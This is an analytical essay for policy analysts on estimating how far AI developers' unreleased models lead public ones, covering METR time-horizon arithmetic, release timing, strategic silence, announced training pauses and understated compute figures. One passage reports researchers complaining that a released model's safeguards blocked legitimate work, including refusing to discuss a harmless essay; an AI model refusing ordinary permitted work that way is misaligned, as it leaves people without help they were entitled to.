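Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, about a month after its staff began using the model. During that month, someone who had tested every public model would still have underestimated what Anthropic's models could do, especially at hacking. Analysts can estimate the gap between public and unreleased models from how long developers have kept past models private and how fast public models improve.

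### When the clock starts and stops

People often quote the gap between a developer's internal and public models in months, but they measure it between different events. The time from the end of training to release includes safety testing and sometimes further training. The time from first internal use to release is how long a developer's staff have a better model than its customers. The time from first internal use to the first public mention is how long outsiders know nothing about the model. This last interval matters most for early warning.

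The olympiad case below comes from *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a report by Acharya and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The other cases come from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

| Model | Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 7 months | OpenAI finishes pre-training | Public release, March 2023 |
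| o1 | At least 10 months | OpenAI has an early form of the method, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | "Months" | OpenAI announces a gold-medal result, July 2025 | Public release |
| Mythos Preview | About 1 month | Anthropic's staff start using it | Anthropic publishes test results, April 2026 |

The seven-month gap for GPT-4 ended when customers could use the model, while the one-month gap for Mythos Preview ended when outsiders could read about it, so the two figures don't show that the gap shrank. Anthropic planned no general release of Mythos Preview, so its delay from internal use to release had no end date.

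The seven-month count for GPT-4 also starts at an earlier stage of the model's development. In August 2022, OpenAI still had to do the post-training that made the model useful, so it did not yet have the GPT-4 that it released in March 2023. Seven months therefore probably overstates OpenAI's lead over its own public models.

The method behind o1 was still secret when press reports mentioned it in November 2023 under the name Q*, and outsiders could not tell from the rumours how well it worked. By contrast, OpenAI announced a specific result from its olympiad model long before anyone outside the company could use the model.

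The capabilities of the models behind the mathematical proofs of late 2026 are harder to estimate. A proof shows that the developer had a capable model by the day the proof appeared, but not how long before. An outsider can learn more by giving the same problem to the best public model, with a similar budget and no internet access. If the public model also finds a proof, the developer's advantage may have come more from persistence or money than from a better model.

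Developers sometimes reveal when they began using a model internally. For instance, a chart of programmers' output in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release.

### Converting months into task length

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. METR pays professionals to attempt many of the tasks, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

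In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If an internal model is *L* months ahead of the best public one, its horizon on this trend is

27 × 2^(*L*/3.6) hours.

A one-month lead implies 27 × 1.21, or about 33 hours. A seven-month lead implies 27 × 3.85, or about 104 hours.

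By the same calculation, an internal model would need a lead of about two months to have a horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week, and about five and a half months to reach 80 hours. An official who wants to know whether a developer already has a model that can do a week-long programming task can therefore ask whether a two-month lead is likely, which is easier to judge from past cases.

The choice of doubling time hardly affects the estimate for a short lead but matters a great deal for a long one. The other three rates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which re-estimated the trend in January 2026.

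| Doubling time | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 34 hours | 55 hours | 142 hours |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 33 hours | 48 hours | 104 hours |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 32 hours | 44 hours | 83 hours |
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 30 hours | 37 hours | 57 hours |

### How the conversion can fail

The starting figure may be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks changed the doubling times by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the estimates of human completion time, as large as the usual difference in speed between people, would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

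Such an error would affect internal and public models alike, so the ratio between their horizons is more reliable than either figure in hours. An analyst can say "about 1.2 times the public horizon" with more confidence than "33 hours".

Loose reporting can do similar damage. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relayed a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a reader takes that to mean 40 hours and starts an estimate there instead of at 27 hours, the difference equals two months of progress, more than Anthropic's head start with Mythos Preview.

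Long tasks are also difficult to measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. It has since added longer tasks, but a horizon of 104 hours is still far beyond anything it has measured in a public model.

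Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, which supports the conversion as long as the pattern continues for tasks that take days.

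The conversion also assumes that an internal model is as capable as the public trend predicts models will be in *L* months. Mythos Preview did not fit this assumption, at least in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the trend. Even an analyst who had learned in March that internal use had just begun, and assumed a one-month lead, would have badly underestimated its hacking ability.

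Mythos Preview was less unusual in general ability. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports outside estimates that put it on trend on Epoch AI's general index, though Anthropic's own version of the index made this less clear. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may not last, or may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of training compute and may have optimised the model more heavily for its internal benchmarks.

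### What kind of work the hours describe

A 104-hour horizon would not mean that a model could replace an employee for two and a half weeks. METR's tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a newcomer to the project could understand from written instructions. The models do worse on open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

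In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. He used the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

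These ratios may exaggerate the difference. If a fifth of the jobs that employees hand to an AI are impossible for anyone, for example because a file is missing, a model can reach an 80% success rate only by completing all the others, however short the jobs are. The benchmark figures were also extrapolated from a general index, not measured by METR. Naam's comparison is still a good reason not to tell an official that an internal model "can do 104 hours of work". It is safer to say that the model may handle self-contained, checkable tasks about four times as long as public models can.

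### One impressive result from an internal model

Outsiders often learn about an internal model from one striking success, and it is tempting to convert the length of that task directly into a lead. METR's curve shows why this goes wrong. It has roughly the form

*p* = σ(*k* × log₂(*H*/*T*)),

where *p* is the chance of success, *H* is the model's horizon, *T* is the length of the task and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's first figures for GPT-5: a 50% success rate on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% on tasks of 25 minutes. Those two points give a *k* of about 0.56.

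If the same *k* applies to newer models, a public model with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 104-hour task about 25% of the time. An internal model seven months ahead would complete it 50% of the time, only twice as often. If the developer tried ten such tasks and announced only the successes, a model no better than the public one would still produce at least one success to announce about 94% of the time.

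A commenter on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* argued that OpenAI's gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, which surprised many people, was on trend if time horizons were doubling every 3.45 months. Google had also reached gold-medal standard, so luck at one company was unlikely to explain the result. But METR expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and olympiad problems are not programming tasks. The result was therefore better evidence about mathematics than about how far ahead OpenAI's internal models were in general.

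### A look inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence about unreleased models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

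The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

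Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. That argument no longer worked once internal models were included, and the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

A widening gap between internal and released models can hide faster progress. Suppose a developer's internal models go from one month ahead of released models to three months ahead over a year. The internal models have then made 14 months of progress at the public rate in 12 months, although the public trend looks unchanged.

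Halving METR's 3.6-month doubling time in response would be wrong, because the twofold estimate compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and uses an index of benchmark scores instead of time horizons. The 3.6-month figure may also already include some of the same acceleration.

### Will the gap shrink or grow?

Shlegeris estimates that working inside a leading AI company would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. His estimate covers everything an employee learns that could help make AI go well, so it isn't a measure of capability lead and can't be converted into a horizon of 44 hours. He ranks early knowledge of what models can do second, behind knowledge of how companies train their models to behave safely and whether their leaders would make good decisions under pressure.

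The figure also reflects Shlegeris's own access to information. He often talks to AI company researchers and hears rumours that most people do not, so an official who relies on published material is probably further behind. Employees, though, know much less about rival companies than about their own. The company staff he asked gave a similar median estimate, but he did not survey them properly.

He expects the gap to shrink in the near term because competition makes companies release models quickly. He thinks this pressure would now keep OpenAI from holding back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. Acharya and Delaney took a different view in August 2025, writing that companies increasingly keep hidden the models that are considerably ahead of public ones. They did not estimate how far ahead these models are. They worried that hidden models could help build their successors,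 so that a security failure in one generation would affect the next.

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from June 2026, predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. It expects delays to grow as governments become more involved in release decisions and stronger models need more testing and safeguards. It also considers it plausible that the public will never get a generation beyond Mythos. One reader asked how AI companies could keep increasing their revenue without selling better models, and the reply put the chance of this at perhaps 10%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so commercial pressure has prevailed so far.

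The post's explanation of why a constant delay could become more serious is more persuasive. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month delay means that internal models have 1.8 times the horizon of public ones. If horizons doubled every 1.8 months, the ratio would be 3.2, and at 0.9 months it would be ten. The post also includes a forecasting model in which AI multiplies the speed of software research. In June 2028, insiders work 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and outsiders with three-month-old models work about twice as fast. By May 2029, insiders work 1,700 times as fast and outsiders 84 times. These figures are speculative and, according to the post, probably overstate the gap because outsiders tend to do work in which AI helps less.

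Even after a model is released, outsiders who test it may underestimate what its developer can do with it. In the comments, several researchers complained that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked legitimate work, and one said the model had refused to discuss an essay that seemed harmless. Companies can also run their models on far more computing power than customers can afford.

Shlegeris also expects the gap to widen if AI speeds up one company's research enough for it to pull ahead, since that company would face less pressure to release its models. The two sides mainly disagree about whether this will happen soon. METR's findings at Anthropic make that more likely, but Anthropic's rivals are still close enough to compete for its customers. California already requires quarterly reports to the state on the risks of internally used models, which may give officials some information even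 if companies become more secretive.

An analyst can express this uncertainty as a probability without settling the argument. If she trusts the trend and thinks there is a 60% chance that the best internal model is at least two months ahead, she should also give a 60% chance that its horizon is at least 40 hours. Because she can't fully trust the trend, she might lower that to 50% or 55%.

### GPT-5 and the false all-clear

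A public model can fall short of expectations and still be in line with the trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after months of high expectations. Many people were disappointed, and some policymakers, including David Sacks at the White House, became less worried about rapid progress.

METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and that of o3, which OpenAI had released about 16 weeks earlier, at 1 hour 32 minutes. These estimates imply a doubling time of about 197 days, almost exactly the average since 2019. When METR repeated its tests on a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it raised its estimates to 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 and 2 hours 1 minute for o3, which shortens the doubling time to about 137 days. Both doubling times are imprecise because the margins of error were wide (1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours for GPT-5), but neither suggests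 a slowdown.

GPT-5 was better evidence against the fastest forecasts than for a slowdown. In METR's first figures, its time horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes. One reader thought this counted strongly against *AI 2027*, a scenario whose curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by August. When they did not, he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress in 2025 had been somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

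Developers also choose which models to sell, and these may not be their most capable. OpenAI had to serve GPT-5 to hundreds of millions of people, so it had good reason to prefer a model that was cheap to run over the strongest one it could build. It had announced its olympiad result only weeks before the release, so outsiders already knew it had an unreleased model that was better at mathematics.

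Suppose an analyst started with a 20% chance that progress was slowing, and then GPT-5 disappointed. A disappointing release might have a 60% chance of happening during a slowdown and a 40% chance even without one, because developers often hold back expensive models and people often expect too much. GPT-5 would then raise the probability of a slowdown only to 27%. If an unreleased model was three times as likely to win olympiad gold without a slowdown as with one, that result would lower the probability to 11%. These numbers are only illustrative, but an analyst who considered GPT-5 alone would have raised the estimate, when the two results together should have lowered it.

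In December 2025, METR published a time-horizon estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, more than twice its August figure for GPT-5.

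## Reading release dates, delays and silence

A release date is the latest date by which a developer had a capability. The developer may have had it for months before then, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and may have picked the day to suit a conference or draw attention away from a rival's launch. Analysts still use release dates to measure progress because the dates are easy to find.

An analyst should date every model by the same event, because mixing events can distort a trend. METR's first figures for o3 and GPT-5 implied a doubling time of about 197 days, counting from one release to the next. But OpenAI had announced o3's results on December 20, 2024, nearly four months before it released the model. Counting from that announcement to GPT-5's release would give a doubling time of about 400 days, wrongly making progress look half as fast.

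### Ordinary and strategic explanations

Most decisions about timing have at least one dull explanation and one strategic one, and both can be true at once.

| Practice | Ordinary explanations | Strategic explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Launching on or just before a rival's date | Safety testing ended that week, or both companies chose the same conference season | To take attention from the rival |
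| Announcing results before there is a product | Safety testing is unfinished, or there are too few chips to serve customers | To stop customers switching, or to impress investors and recruits |
| Testing a model under an alias | The developer wants honest feedback, or is choosing between variants | To start rumours, or to see how the model ranks before committing to it |
| Delaying or stopping research papers | Patent applications, unrepaired security flaws, busy researchers | To keep methods from rivals, or to hide weaknesses |
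| Going quiet | A failed training run, a chip shortage, longer safety testing | To hide a lead from rivals or regulators |

### Launch days and early results

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Google's date had been public for weeks. A quarter has about 65 working days, so a launch on a random one would fall on the eve or first day of a particular event about 3% of the time. Coincidence is more likely than that figure suggests, because rivals hold many events. If there were ten in the quarter, the chance of launching on the eve or first day of at least one would be up to 31%.

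A suspiciously timed launch is a reason to check which parts of the product customers can use. GPT-4o's text abilities were available almost immediately. OpenAI had also demonstrated a fluent new voice mode, but in June it postponed the first trial by a month. It said it needed to improve the model's ability to refuse certain content and to prepare its computers for millions of users. A small group of subscribers received the voice mode at the end of July.

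OpenAI announced results for o3 in December 2024, before it had a product. Sam Altman said in February 2025 that the company would not release o3 separately, then reversed the decision in April. He explained that combining OpenAI's models into GPT-5 was harder than expected and that the company wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand. These are ordinary reasons, although the December announcement also gave customers a reason to wait for OpenAI's next model while DeepSeek released R1.

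The wait for o3 was short by the standards of older software. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) cites Bayus, Jain and Rao's study of software announcements, in which at least six months passed between announcement and launch for 60% of the products, and at least a year for 22%.

### Models under invented names

In late April 2024, a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena without a named developer. Users noticed that it was unusually good, and many guessed that it came from OpenAI. Two similarly named models followed in early May. After OpenAI launched GPT-4o, one of its researchers confirmed that the company had been testing a version of that model on Chatbot Arena.

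Someone who had tried the anonymous model would have had about two weeks' notice. That was enough time to prepare questions for the launch, but not to change a policy. An alias is weak evidence about what will come out, since developers test variants they never release, as Meta did with Llama 4. A model's own answer about who made it is unreliable, because models often repeat names from their training data. The analyst can get better evidence by asking the anonymous model a few private questions and comparing its answers with those of later releases.

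### Papers that appear late

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers told the newspaper that it had become harder to publish work that might help competitors or make Google's Gemini models look bad. The company replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

Under such a rule, a new paper describes methods at least half a year old. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models' horizons will have more than tripled by the time outsiders read it. The embargo shows that managers think some of their research is valuable, but outsiders can infer little from it about any particular missing paper, because the rule covers modest results as well as great ones.

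A halt in publication can be very informative when it affects a whole field. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov found that American and British papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. One laboratory might stop publishing because its research has failed, but many productive laboratories are unlikely to fail at once.

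### When a developer goes quiet

After R1, many people expected DeepSeek to release a successor, R2, within months. The company improved R1 and V3 during 2025, but its next major model, V4, did not appear until April 2026, 15 months after R1. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

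That report combined two ordinary explanations, a shortage of suitable chips and a failed training run. V4's test results fit them. If DeepSeek had spent 15 months hiding a lead, V4 should have beaten the best American models, but it was four to eight months behind them.

A developer may also hold back a finished model so that defenders can use it first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race between a defender and an attacker. The defender must find a flaw, write a repair, test it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. If both get the model at once, the slower defender stays behind. Early access helps the defender, but the developer loses revenue during the delay. This explanation for a delay is easier to check than most because the defenders know about the model. Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla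 used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release of the model.

### When news of progress discourages rivals

*Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) considers firms in a research race that can show how promising their research is only by releasing information that competitors can use. Such a firm gives up part of its advantage to convince an audience such as investors. If AI developers behave this way, a company that urgently needs money has more reason to reveal progress than one that has just raised several billion dollars, so its silence is stronger evidence that it has little progress to report.

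In *Strategic Information Disclosure and Competition for an Imperfectly Protected Innovation*, Jansen (2010) asks how disclosure depends on the share of an innovation's revenue that leaks to rivals. In this theory, firms reveal everything about how productive their research is when the innovator's revenue is either fully protected or completely unprotected, but only part or nothing when protection is partial. AI developers are probably in the intermediate case, since rivals can often copy a method within months but the first company to use it still earns a good deal. The theory would therefore predict partial disclosure even if no developer had anything unusual to hide.

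Gill shows why silence can come from both the weakest and the strongest projects. In his model, a leader has finished the first stage of its research, with results that range in strength from 0 to 1, and must decide whether to pay for the second stage and whether to publish its results. Publishing proves that the leader is serious, which may persuade a follower to give up, but it also helps the follower catch up.

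Suppose the second stage costs 0.5, and each firm's product is worth 20% less if both firms finish. Suppose also that a follower with worse results can close half the gap by reading the leader's publication. Solving Gill's model with these numbers gives three kinds of leader:

| Leader's results | What the leader does | Share of all leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | Gives up and publishes nothing | 18% |
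| 0.18 to 0.31 | Continues and publishes | 13% |
| Above 0.31 | Continues in secret | 69% |

About 80% of the silent leaders have strong results, and the rest have abandoned the project. The leaders that publish have mediocre results. If a publication let a follower close only a tenth of the gap, every leader that continued would publish, and silence would always mean that the leader had abandoned the project. An analyst interpreting a silence therefore needs some idea of how much rivals could learn from a publication.

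In Kocourek's model, *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, a firm gains by revealing a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival has not revealed one. A company can also slow its rivals by giving its technology away, according to *Some like it free*, because they then wait and copy it instead of doing their own research. In Jansen's *Share to Scare* (2026), a firm shares technology to look tougher than its competitor expected, and the incentive to be the only one sharing is strongest for technologies of middling quality.

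### When it spurs them on

In Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, news of progress makes a rival speed up, so laboratories with valuable leads keep quiet more often. Laboratory B sees only whether laboratory A publishes a warning, then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates. B can still catch up with A, but without a warning it prefers its planned pace.

In Ding's numerical example, B gains 10 from accelerating if A is advanced and nothing if it is not. Accelerating also reduces B's payoff by 3, and by another 3 in added risk once a warning has confirmed the danger. B therefore accelerates after a warning only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that A is advanced. Of all laboratories with evidence of danger, 70% are advanced, so B would accelerate after every warning if the law forced them to publish. When warnings are voluntary, advanced laboratories keep quiet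 more often than the others, so exactly 60% of the laboratories that issue warnings are advanced. B is then indifferent between accelerating and not, and accelerates after about 61% of warnings.

Ding's main result is that a voluntary warning will sometimes provoke a rival if and only if a randomly chosen piece of the same evidence would. A larger reward for warnings makes the race worse, but someone who studied only the warnings would notice almost no change. In the example, the share of warnings that B responds to rises from 61% to 100%, while the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory stays at about 60%.

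Ding's assumptions fit today's leading developers better than Gill's do. The leaders are typically a few months apart, and none is likely to abandon AI because a competitor publishes a good result, though smaller companies might. A leader with close rivals has good reason to keep quiet, so its silence should not count heavily against it.

An analyst can test whether an announcement spurred a rival by comparing what the rival did next with what it had already scheduled. Ding also recommends separating new research from defensive steps, such as giving more security companies access to an existing model.

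### How much a silence is worth

Suppose a developer has announced nothing important for much longer than usual. An analyst considers two explanations equally likely: the developer is holding back a strong model, or its training has gone badly. She thinks a silence this long has a probability of 0.5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, so the silence lowers the probability of a strong model only slightly, from 50% to about 45%.

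She needs a second observation that is much more likely under one explanation than the other. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate what to look for.

| Second observation | If a strong model is held back | If training went badly | Chance of a strong model after both observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside companies confirm that they are testing an unreleased model | 40% | 5% | 87% |
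| She asks the likely testers, and none confirms it | 60% | 95% | 34% |
| Several senior training researchers leave | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| The chief executive hints at something remarkable | 70% | 60% | 49% |

Confirmation from testers is useful evidence that a model has not failed, because a developer with a failed model has little to give them. An executive might give a hint whether or not the model had failed, so the hint is almost useless as evidence.

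A longer silence also suggests more strongly that training has gone badly, because a developer holding back a strong model gives up more each month as rivals catch up. If a silence of over a year has a probability of 0.05 when the developer has a strong model and 0.3 when training has gone badly, the likelihood ratio is 0.17, and the chance of a strong model falls from 50% to 14%. DeepSeek's 15-month silence would have justified similar pessimism.

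Flyorov's inference was much stronger because several laboratories had stopped publishing at the same time. If five laboratories each have a 60% chance of falling silent after a failure, and their failures are unrelated, all five will fall silent only about 8% of the time. If a joint decision to keep secrets would silence all five 50% of the time, their silence is about six times as likely under secrecy as under unrelated failures.

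### Anthropic's six-week delay

Announced pauses need the same treatment. On November 30, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. He also said that no incident had prompted the decision.

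The six-week pause in pre-training may have an ordinary explanation. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one pre-training run and was using its computers for post-training before the next. The explanation could also be strategic, since Amodei was asking Congress for rules that would slow his competitors too. Investors did not seem to think the delay would hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though the essay also contained other news.

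Suppose an analyst thinks the delay is equally likely to be a real sacrifice or a convenient gap. If Anthropic would announce 90% of real sacrifices and 60% of convenient gaps, the announcement raises the probability of a real sacrifice to 60%. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. If such a move is four times as likely with a real sacrifice as with a convenient gap, the probability rises to 86%.

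The figure for staff comes from Anthropic, so it deserves that weight only if someone else confirms it. In September, after earlier temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. They could check both the transfers and the training schedule.

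OpenAI's account of its pause earlier in the year is easier to believe. Altman said a security breach had forced the company to stop training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The explanation embarrassed OpenAI, and the breach also affected Hugging Face, which could have contradicted it if it were false.

Even a sincere pause may hardly change when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week pre-training delay at a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. An official who postponed a deadline by six weeks would therefore set it about 39 days too late.

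Lifland expects more from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors, provided the company continues it.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pre-training delay of six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
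| A 60–90 day wait for every new model, as Amodei proposes for US law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently support Lifland's estimates.

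Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can be substantial for a company even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by pausing for six weeks, but its rivals would keep working.

Announcing a delay also reveals a schedule. Outsiders now know that Anthropic plans to start pre-training in January. If pre-training takes two to four months, and post-training and testing take another two to seven, the new model would be ready for release between about May and December 2027. Anthropic could still release a stronger model sooner by doing more post-training on an existing one, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

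## Spotting understated capabilities, computing power and costs

Analysts who have learned to distrust marketing claims may not question a figure that makes a developer look weaker or smaller than it is. An understated figure is also harder to notice than a missing one, because it looks like an ordinary disclosure.

Proven cases of understatement are rare. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes ways companies might get around the European Union's AI Act. It found little documentation of companies doing so, partly because the law was new, and relied heavily on examples from other industries. An analyst will usually start with a company's motive and then have to look for evidence that the company acted on it.

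### Rules and contracts that reward understatement

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties, such as notifying the European Commission. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An analyst should check the current text of both laws before using these numbers, because the Commission can amend the EU threshold and a California agency must recommend any changes to that state's definitions every year from 2027.

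Developers close to a compute threshold have the strongest incentive to understate their compute. DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of the EU threshold and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, by Meta's own figure, about 3.8 times the threshold, so understating compute by 20% would not have moved either model across it. Leading developers also pass such thresholds quickly. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, puts the growth in training compute at more than fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer goes from a tenth of a threshold to the full threshold in about 20 months.

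Lying to a regulator would be a poor way to save on compliance, because the fines can be much larger than the savings. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or €30 million for a company with revenue of €1 billion. A company might gain much more by keeping its methods secret or avoiding a delay, but it can often do that legally by designing a model to stay below the regulatory threshold.

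| Reason to understate | Rule or contract behind it | What the public evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid regulation | Compute thresholds in the EU and California | Only a motive |
| To hide restricted chips | US export controls | Suspicion: US officials accused DeepSeek of having banned chips, and Nvidia disputed it |
| To keep money or rights under a contract | Terms that change when a model reaches a stated capability | Only a motive, which may favour exaggeration instead |
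| To deter thieves or avoid alerting rivals | None, apart from ordinary trade secrecy | Companies openly withhold information, but that does not prove they understate anything |
| To hide the use of a rival's model in training | Terms of service that forbid customers to build competing models with its output | Suspicion: some OpenAI researchers reportedly believed DeepSeek had done this |

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows why an analyst needs to know a contract's terms. Under the version the companies announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). This gave OpenAI a financial reason to claim AGI early and Microsoft a reason to doubt the claim. A contract that ended OpenAI's income at the same point would have given OpenAI a reason to delay the claim.

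Google, for example, declined to name its main sources of new human-generated training data "for safety and security reasons", according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on what they disclose. Because Google withheld this information openly, readers can allow for the gap, which they could not do if the company had given a false list.

### What a compute figure leaves out

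A compute figure can be correct and still understate what a model needed. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes

6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is 20% above the EU line. Now suppose that the developer calls the first 15 trillion tokens "pre-training" and the other 5 trillion, which consist of worked solutions, a later stage. If it publishes a figure for pre-training alone, the figure is 9 × 10²⁴, or 10% below the line.

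The formula also omits the computing that produced the training material. A model performs about two operations per parameter to write a token, and training it on that token takes about six more. Suppose a larger model, with 300 billion active parameters, wrote the 5 trillion tokens of worked solutions. Suppose also that during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), the new model wrote another 5 trillion tokens of its own attempts at problems and learned from all of them. Finally, suppose the developer had abandoned an earlier training run halfway through.

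| Work counted | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Later stage | 6 × 100 billion × 5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 × 100 billion × 5 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Writing the worked solutions | 2 × 300 billion × 5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Abandoned run | 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |

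The largest total is 2.8 times the smallest, although every number in the table is accurate.

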